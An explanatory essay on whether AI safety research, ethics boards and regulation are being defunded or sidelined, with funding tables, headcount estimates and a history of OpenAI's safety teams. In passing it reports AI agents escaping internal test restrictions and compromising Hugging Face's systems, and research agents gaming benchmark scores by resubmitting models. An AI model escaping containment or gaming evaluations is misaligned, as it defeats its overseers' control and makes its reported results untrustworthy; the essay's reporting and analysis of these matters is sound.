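# Whether AI safety research, ethics boards and regulation are losing out to deployment speed

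## What it means to defund or sideline AI safety

AI safety is research and engineering that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. Much of it happens inside the companies that build and sell the most capable models, so the people who look for reasons to delay a product often work for the same company as the people who want to release it. Since ChatGPT opened a mass market for these models in late 2022, AI companies have closed, merged or moved many of the teams that check their products, rewritten some of their safety promises and pressed for lighter rules. Governments have delayed or revoked some regulation. In the same period, some safety teams and public testing institutes have grown, companies have held back some releases, and new laws have taken effect.

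Critics often say that companies and governments are defunding or sidelining AI safety. Defunding a team means cutting its budget, while sidelining it means taking away its influence but leaving its budget alone. A team can also lose funding and keep its influence.

### Who checks a model before release

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to the National Law Review, California law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

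A model goes through further steps between the end of training and its public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's precautions into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to the outside world. During internal deployment, when staff use the model, it tests the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors what the model does. During external deployment, it adds protections against misuse and misbehaviour at the scale of public use.

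A developer's safety team studies, tests for and tries to reduce severe harms, including loss of control. Between training and release, it tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and advises on safeguards. For scale, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A responsible-AI team works on fairness, privacy, misuse and other social harms. For example, its staff measure how a model treats different groups of users and propose fixes to the product team. They are often brought in late, and interviews in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describe product teams that consulted them when a model was already trained and close to deployment.

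An ethics board is a group, usually of outsiders, that advises a company on whether and how to build or sell a technology. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) write that before a launch such a board could review the risks of a particular model, commission an outside audit and take reports from whistleblowers. It could also veto the launch, but only if its decisions bind the company, which they need not do.

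Outside evaluators are independent organisations, such as the non-profit METR, that test a developer's models or investigate incidents but depend on the developer for access. The US and British governments also run testing institutes. The US institute, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department and was previously called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both examine models for dangerous capabilities and can share their findings with the developer before launch. A regulator, such as the European Commission under the European Union's AI Act, enforces legal duties and can penalise companies that breach them.

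Most of these bodies can examine a model, but far fewer can stop it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argue that no structure currently connects them. In their account, companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can warn but not stop anything.

### Four things that can move separately

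Safety research on large models is expensive, so defunding it is first a matter of money and computing power. Experiments compete with training runs and paying customers for the same chips. Spending totals are hard to interpret because companies can count very different activities as safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. That is a large safety expense, but it covers watching models at work and may not support any research into why they misbehave.

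Staff numbers are easier to count but can also mislead. A company can raise its safety headcount by relabelling an existing team as a safety team. Ten senior researchers who join a project at the start may also matter more than thirty reviewers who see the product a week before launch.

Release authority is the formal power to delay, condition or block a model's launch, which an advisory role lacks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, an internal safety group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) shows how little influence an advisory role can have. It draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies, and finds that they had much more control over measuring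 problems than over fixing them. One scientist, assigned to a major launch three months before the shipping date, recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best," even though the employer had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The interviews predate the current generation of products and concern responsible-AI staff, so they can't settle how safety teams fare in 2026, but they do establish that a company can have ethics staff and formal procedures and still ignore the findings. Not all the interviewees resented their limited role, and several thought that product managers should make the final decision and that their own job was to inform it.

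A company's safety commitment has legal force if someone outside the company can enforce it. Frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, began as voluntary commitments. California has since made them enforceable for the largest developers, even if the wording stays the same. The California Legislature's analysis of the 2025 act describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. That maximum is small, equal to 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company counts as "large". OpenAI now maintains two overlapping documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under legal requirements, and its Preparedness Framework defines the company's own approach, including practices that go further than the law requires.

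Governments can also influence AI companies without making a rule, so a count of statutes would miss some of their influence. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

The four can diverge widely. For example, over two years a hypothetical company might grow fivefold, double its safety team and reorganise how it approves launches, while its home state passes a law.

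| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Safety team | 20 | 40 |
| Safety team as share of staff | 2% | 0.8% |
| Computing power for safety work | 5 units of 100 | 50 units of 1,000 |
| Launches per year | 4 | 20 |
| Release authority | Head of safety can delay a launch | Head of safety advises an executive, who decides |
| Legal force | None | Fines for breaking the published safety policy |

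The company can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety team and given it ten times the computing power, even if, as a former employee can point out, safety staff have shrunk by more than half as a share of the company and can no longer delay a launch. The company can also cite the new law as proof of accountability, while the former employee can object that it replaced a working veto with a modest fine.

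The measures also affect one another, because legal force can give a team authority that its own company never gave it. According to interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues, the most effective way to change a product was to show that a regulation required the change. One participant said that if a lawyer confirmed the requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement."

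### Absolute and relative decline

The hypothetical safety team grew from 20 people to 40 but shrank from 2 per cent of staff to 0.8 per cent. Which change matters depends on the work. A better way to detect deception in language models can apply to every model the company makes, and 40 researchers will probably find more such methods than 20, however large the rest of the company is. But staff have to repeat safety checks for each launch, and the company went from five safety staff per launch in Year 1 to two in Year 3.

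The denominator also matters. A company that hires 3,000 salespeople lowers the share of its staff who work on safety without changing how it tests models. Comparing safety resources with the staff and computing power used to make models more capable is more informative, though companies seldom publish these figures.

Time may be the best measure of whether safety work is losing out to speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two durations for each generation of model: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents it had fixed in advance. What they call "review debt" accumulates when a company starts on the next generation before it has dealt with the open findings from the last. Their example is from OpenAI, where AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) escaped the restrictions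 on internal tests between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The paper argues for a set of reforms and contains no data on how the two durations have changed across the industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that no particular ratio between the durations marks the point of danger, and that a long review can still be a bad one.

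### Reorganisations, resignations and closed teams

Much of the public case that companies are sidelining safety rests on events that reporters can see from outside, such as a team closing, its leader resigning or a new organisation chart appearing. Alone, such an event reveals little about any of the four measures. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) noted that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. A merger is just as ambiguous. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI combined its safety and research organisations in July. Such a merger may bring safety specialists closer to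 the people who build the models, or put them under managers whose success depends on building faster.

After a safety team closes, the useful questions are whether the tests continue with the same computing power, whether the specialists stay and still spend their time on safety, and, if the old team could delay a launch, who can do so now. A closure that ends the tests and leaves nobody able to delay a launch is strong evidence of displacement. If the same people run the same tests and report to someone with more authority than before, the closure may even have been an improvement.

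Resignations are more informative because the person leaving has seen the inside, but the sample is skewed, since contented staff rarely publish essays about being content. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October 2026 and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. Robinson also called his former colleagues smart and hard-working. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems and working more with outside testers. Robinson's account is good evidence of how the pace looked to a well-placed employee, but much weaker evidence about budgets.

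Opening a safety team, like closing one, proves little about how a company treats safety. Sociologists who study organisations use the term "decoupling" for what happens when a company sets up a committee or policy that earns it legitimacy and then carries on as before. Ahlawat and colleagues apply the idea to AI, as do Rosenbacke and colleagues.

### Displacement or integration

People who accept the same facts about these events still disagree about what they amount to.

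On the displacement reading, commercial pressure is pushing safety work aside, even if no one acts in bad faith. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that no company can slow its rivals, so a developer that pauses alone risks its place at the frontier and may leave the world no safer. Large financial commitments add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Some leaders within the labs are also concerned about the pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

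On the integration reading, safety work is growing and becoming part of ordinary product development. The Next Web, setting out this side of the case, observed that a central risk team can end up just filing warnings, while specialists who sit with the engineers can change the system as it is built. Companies also have a commercial reason to care about safety, since businesses are unlikely to pay for agents that break into other people's computers. And companies have slowed down. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that, after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might cross OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models bound for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. In September it held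 back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, quoted in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

Those delays are evidence for integration and are hard to explain with simple versions of the displacement reading, but they followed a public embarrassment. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff gained unusual control over products during a crisis, when executives feared for the company's reputation, so restraint in the months after a breach is a poor guide to what happens in a quiet year. Their interviews also suggest that even where integration works, it has a limit: concerns got attention when staff could present them as matters of product quality or legal compliance, and other concerns rarely did. A company might become very good at preventing failures that annoy customers while neglecting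 a remote danger that no customer would notice until too late.

Figures on money and staff could help show whether safety work is being displaced or integrated. A fall in safety's share of computing power as launches sped up would suggest displacement, as would specialists leaving without being replaced. Integration would be more likely if spending on tests kept pace with spending on training, or if specialists moved into product teams with protected time for safety work.

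Records of individual decisions would be better evidence still, but outsiders rarely see them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer name the person responsible for a decision, state when the arrangement took effect, publish a number that others can measure, and show that it has used or tested its power to stop. They give less weight to the number of stops than to the number of decisions that changed after someone objected, because frequent stops can mean either vigilant supervision or careless work earlier on. A series of written warnings that executives overrode to meet a launch date would be hard to reconcile with integration, and displacement would be hard to defend if companies repeatedly gave up revenue to fix a problem that no outsider had yet noticed.

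## How much money and how many people go to AI safety

Estimates of the size of the AI safety field come mostly from volunteers and grantmakers, who piece them together from staff pages, grant databases and job adverts. These estimates are fairly informative about charities and research groups, but much less so about AI developers, which control most of the computing power.

### People

The most detailed recent headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. The author reached these figures by listing more than a hundred organisations, looking at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and making an "intuitive guess" at the headcount of each.

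By this count, Anthropic has 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta's superintelligence group 5. The UK AISI has 50, more than any of them.

The developers' numbers look low. The author counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), which leaves out an engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards. One reader of the analysis put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that the update had raised the figures for earlier years and suggested that the current figure might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. The author conceded that the developers' figures could be underestimates.

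The growth rate is even less reliable. The analysis fits a 21 per cent annual rise in technical safety staff, which a reader contrasted with perhaps 30 to 40 per cent a year for staff who make models more capable. But the calculation uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010 and leaves out any growth from hiring at existing organisations. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 estimates gives about 26 per cent a year, although part of that comes from finding groups that the first count missed. The number of safety staff has probably grown more slowly than the number of capability staff, but I wouldn't estimate the gap from this evidence.

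Safety staff are a tiny share of a company's workforce. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so 15 technical safety researchers made up 0.5 per cent of them. Adding the ten governance staff in the same analysis raises the share to 0.8 per cent, and doubling both counts to allow for an undercount raises it to 1.7 per cent. Safety researchers would be a larger share of research staff alone, since the 3,000 include salespeople and lawyers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That is true of the developers' technical teams, at least on the narrow count, but the whole field would need three or four planes.

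### Grants

Charitable money is easier to trace. The biggest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

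Some of this money will take years to reach researchers. The recent awards include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab; $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress; and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists figures for thirteen funders, including Manifund itself, a platform for small grants. The totals below are sums of the bulletin's entries.

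| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2025 includes $85m from a fund for global catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate; no public list of the grants by 1 November |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Longview has removed the page that gave its 2026 target |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2026 figure is a ceiling and includes other causes |
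| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Comes from a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommendations, some of them still subject to change |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Some pass on money from the larger funders |
| Total | $566m | $1.85bn | Contains double counting |

Double counting is hard to avoid because grantmakers fund one another. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants too. Announcements by recipients cause the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes commitments to one research group in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, so adding that sum to the funders' totals counts it twice.

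Other errors lead to undercounting. Manifund took Coefficient's $409 million from a public grants database that omits some awards, including the $160 million for Resolution. By mid-October 2026, the database listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two relevant funds, less than a third of what Coefficient expects to commit that year.

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 per cent of the 2025 total and 54 per cent of the 2026 total, so the field depends heavily on the decisions of very few donors. Coefficient is trying to raise money from more donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. That figure covers every cause it supports, from global health to animal welfare.

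The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become the second-largest funder. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", and Manifund extrapolated its $250 million figure from that. The programme covers model safety, biological and cyber defences, and AI's effects on young people, so only part of it would count as AI safety on a strict definition. Across all its programmes, the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments by late September and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy reporting that Manifund cites.

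Nobody seems to have produced a reliable worldwide total for public research grants. Manifund lists a few schemes, most of them small beside Coefficient's budget. The UK AISI's Alignment Project has pooled more than £27 million, but only part of that is public money, because its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which works with CAISI (now CAISSI) and offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and related subjects. Nvidia has promised British safety and security research computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. Because this is the company's valuation of its own product, it is a poor guide to how much cash researchers will receive.

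### A ratio, worked three ways

For comparison with these grants, *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, against revenue of $13.07 billion. The figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified.

The AI safety funders listed by Manifund together gave $566 million in 2025, about 1.7 per cent of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent that year.

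A narrower definition would count only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, leaving out policy work. Coefficient reports $351 million under that heading, and Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million for scientific research on safety. The other funders' totals can't be split this way, so they are excluded. The sum is $361 million, and the ratio falls to 1.1 per cent.

A wider definition would include the computing power OpenAI used for safety. Roughly $17 billion of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. Assuming that all of this bought computing power and that 5 per cent of it went to safety, OpenAI spent $850 million on computing power for safety, more than all the listed philanthropists combined. Including that amount would raise the safety total to $1.42 billion, or 4.2 per cent of the $34 billion.

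| Definition of safety spending in 2025 | Amount | Share of $34bn |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grants | $361m | 1.1% |
| All grants in Manifund's list | $566m | 1.7% |
| All grants plus an assumed 5% of OpenAI's computing bill | $1.42bn | 4.2% |

The estimate varies by a factor of four, mostly because of the one input that is a guess. It also overstates the relative size of the grants, because it divides money from many donors by the costs of a single developer. Including Google's and Anthropic's costs would lower all three percentages.

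*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock market filing, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $1.85 billion in grants expected for 2026 is about 0.2 per cent of that, although Anthropic will pay the $800 billion over several years.

### What companies leave out

The 5 per cent in the wider calculation comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a developer divides its chips. Its baseline assumes that 50 per cent go to capability research, 45 per cent to serving customers and 5 per cent to safety research. The nearest thing to a measurement is Gan's calculation, from one developer's 2026 accounts, that at least 73 per cent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes both capability and safety research, so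 it sets no useful limit on either.

Developers don't routinely publish how much of their computing power goes to safety, how much they spend on safety staff, or how many safety researchers they employ compared with capability researchers. They also rarely explain what they count as safety work. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured was unusual in naming a share. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use, but without figures on safety spending and staffing, outsiders can't tell how far any company is from that target.

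Disclosure alone wouldn't show how much goes to safety, because a lot of work has two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could count that work as safety spending to look responsible, or leave it out to reassure investors about costs. Gan notes that an inspector could detect large amounts of computing power and perhaps distinguish training from customer use, but would find it harder to separate safety research from capability research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

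### Counting papers

Safety's share of papers at ten leading conferences rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026). The conferences nearly tripled in size over that period, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,290. The study used a language model to assign each of 69,290 papers one main subject based on its title and abstract.

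Safety here means aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and excludes AI ethics and the reliability of narrower systems. Silva and Oduro are concerned that safety research has overtaken ethics research without taking up the subjects that ethics research covers. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Growth in safety research therefore can't replace the work of responsible-AI teams.

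*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives much higher shares because it covers only papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025, and counts reliability along with safety. Of the papers it covers, 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20 per cent) and 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14 per cent) were on safety or reliability. The corporate work concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, with much less on policy or the risks that appear after a product's release.

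Counts of each company's safety papers depend on how papers are credited. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It includes a paper if the company's website lists it or if the first author gives the company as an affiliation. A paper with a university student as first author and five co-authors at OpenAI would therefore count only if it appeared on OpenAI's website.

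A bigger problem is that companies choose what to publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found a notable fall in generative AI papers from several institutions, with Google DeepMind's among the steepest. If a company writes 80 capability papers and 20 safety papers a year but keeps 60 of the capability papers secret for commercial reasons, the safety share of its publications rises from 20 to 50 per cent, although nobody has changed what they work on. Publication counts can also understate safety work, since a team that spends the year testing unreleased models or watching for misuse may publish almost nothing.

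### Whether the totals fell

The field-wide totals rose, so it is wrong to describe AI safety as a whole as being defunded. By Manifund's figures, charitable commitments more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. The estimated headcount nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and the number of safety papers multiplied. Double counting and better record-keeping explain some of this growth, but only very large errors could be hiding a decline.

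Some funders, however, have cut back. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backed individual researchers and small projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started in 2023 with a little over $10 million. It has announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. The sums are small, but the AI Safety Fund's decline is awkward for the companies because it was one of the few sources of industry money for outside researchers.

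It is harder to say whether safety has kept pace with everything else. Headcount has probably lagged, grants have grown fast from a low base, and the most important figures, those for computing power, are missing. In Gan's scenario, a developer's computing power doubles every six months. A company could truthfully say it had made no cuts whether it kept its safety team's share at 5 per cent or kept the team's amount of computing power fixed. After a year, the first policy would give the team four times as much computing power, while the second would reduce its share to 1.25 per cent.

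Most of the visible growth is also outside the companies that develop AI. A charity can pay for better tests or a new research institute, but it can't give anyone the authority to stop a launch, and its grantees may have no access to a model before release. If philanthropists gave more, total safety funding could rise even while companies cut the safety teams closest to their products.

### When AI agents do the research

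Headcounts may soon be a poor measure of how much safety research gets done. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score on several public benchmarks and shared the result with the others. An automated check rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

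On all ten problems, the leading method also outperformed the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans covered, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for the experiments, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

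Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as fair, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. In a second experiment, which was closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Trained on this data, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit of the same ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

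If these results carry over to other safety work, 15 researchers with plenty of computing power could achieve more than 100 without it, and a company could cut its safety staff while increasing its output. Paper counts would also become a less reliable measure of safety work. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote 1,601 short papers, one for each method, nearly three-quarters as many as the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences over six years.

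The objection is limited because developers can use the same agents for capability research, so cheap labour doesn't by itself improve safety's relative position. Chen and colleagues warn that safety may even fall behind, because feedback on capability is easier to get, while some failures will appear only when a model works for days on end and will be slow to study. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

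All ten problems had benchmarks, but much of alignment research has nothing comparable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that many important tasks are "fuzzy" and hard to supervise. Agents working on them could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, even if no agent attempts sabotage. A developer would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. On this argument, agents increase the value of human researchers who can tell whether a plausible safety result is true. No existing headcount records how many such researchers there are.

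## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the consequences of very advanced AI: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed a fourth, Preparedness, which the company denies. The four teams' work ranged from technical research to explaining the company's mission to its own staff, so the number of closures is less informative than what each team did and where its people went.

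### Superalignment and the 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team worked on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Developers train today's models partly by having humans judge their answers, a method that stops working once humans can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving this problem within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. Other AI systems would help supervise it, and the team would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Other staff remained responsible for ChatGPT's safety, and OpenAI mentioned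 no role for the team in approving products.

The company also promised computing power, in two slightly different wordings. Near the top of the announcement, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", apparently meaning the new team. Further down, it pledged the same share "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second wording, OpenAI could count work by people outside Superalignment toward the pledge.

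*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team received far less than 20 per cent, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set the team's regular allocation in a quarterly budget. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

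All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to the story. The sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start, in which case the shortage can't have been a punishment for the board crisis.

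Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what it had promised, and one source said the team never found out. The promise could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of it at the end. The table compares these readings, assuming that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Owed in the first year | Owed over four years |
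|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units | 80 units |
| 5% every year | 5 units | 20 units |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 unit | 20 units |

Superalignment lasted about ten months. A team that received one unit in that time would have had roughly a twentieth of what it was owed on the first reading and all of it on the third. Kahn's sources make a strong case that OpenAI broke the pledge as most readers would have understood it, but a lawyer could defend the company on the other two readings. OpenAI also closed the team, the main recipient, before any later instalments came due. It may have spent the remainder on alignment work elsewhere, but outsiders have no figures to check this.

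The words "to date" also tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that power had doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it would have grown from 100 units to 400 in a year, and the pledged 20 units would have been 5 per cent of the total. After four years they would have been less than 0.1 per cent. To make the pledge checkable, OpenAI would have had to publish an amount of computing power and a schedule, define which work counted, and let an outsider see the records.

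### Why Leike left

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, of whom there were about 25.

Fortune (2024) quoted Leike as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities for quite some time, until we reached a breaking ...". He thought OpenAI was long overdue in taking the implications of artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. OpenAI defines AGI roughly as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Leike said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever was much more positive when he left, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

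Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and set out a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on systems that didn't yet exist. So the closure changed what kind of safety research OpenAI favoured, as well as how much computing power one team got. Leike, who thought the company was already late, saw this as the wrong direction, though someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could call it a sensible correction.

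### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, a policy team that was meant to work out how OpenAI and the rest of society should prepare for AGI. OpenAI disbanded the team when he resigned in October 2024, after more than six years at the company. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the team's economic researchers went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the others joined teams that Brundage didn't name. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have given the team's size.

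Brundage complained of growing restrictions on what he could publish, and expected people to take his warnings more seriously if he left the industry. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab" was ready for AGI, though he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree, and he still encouraged others to work there. OpenAI offered him money, computing credits and early access to models for his independent research. He hesitated to accept because the help might compromise his independence, or appear to. He left on friendlier terms than Leike, but OpenAI still lost an in-house team that studied whether the company was ready for AGI.

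Mission Alignment was a smaller team whose name is easy to misread. Altman announced it in September 2024 with Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher, in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". He left the company five months later.

Gizmodo suggested that Mission Alignment was Superalignment's successor. OpenAI has described the team in conflicting ways. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the team worked to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like technical research. But according to Data Phoenix, an AI news site, OpenAI also called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. The second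 description fits better with a team of seven people and with Platformer's account that OpenAI created it to promote the mission. If that description is right, closing the team took little or nothing away from alignment research, and lists that count Superalignment and Mission Alignment as equal losses overstate the damage.

### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, according to a memo to staff from the chief research officer, Mark Chen, that Wired reporter Zeff obtained. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, replaced him on an interim basis and reports to Glaese.

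Chen argued that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence", that releases came closer together, and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. He said in a statement to Zeff that integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Holmes had considered a similar case in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* in 2024, when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

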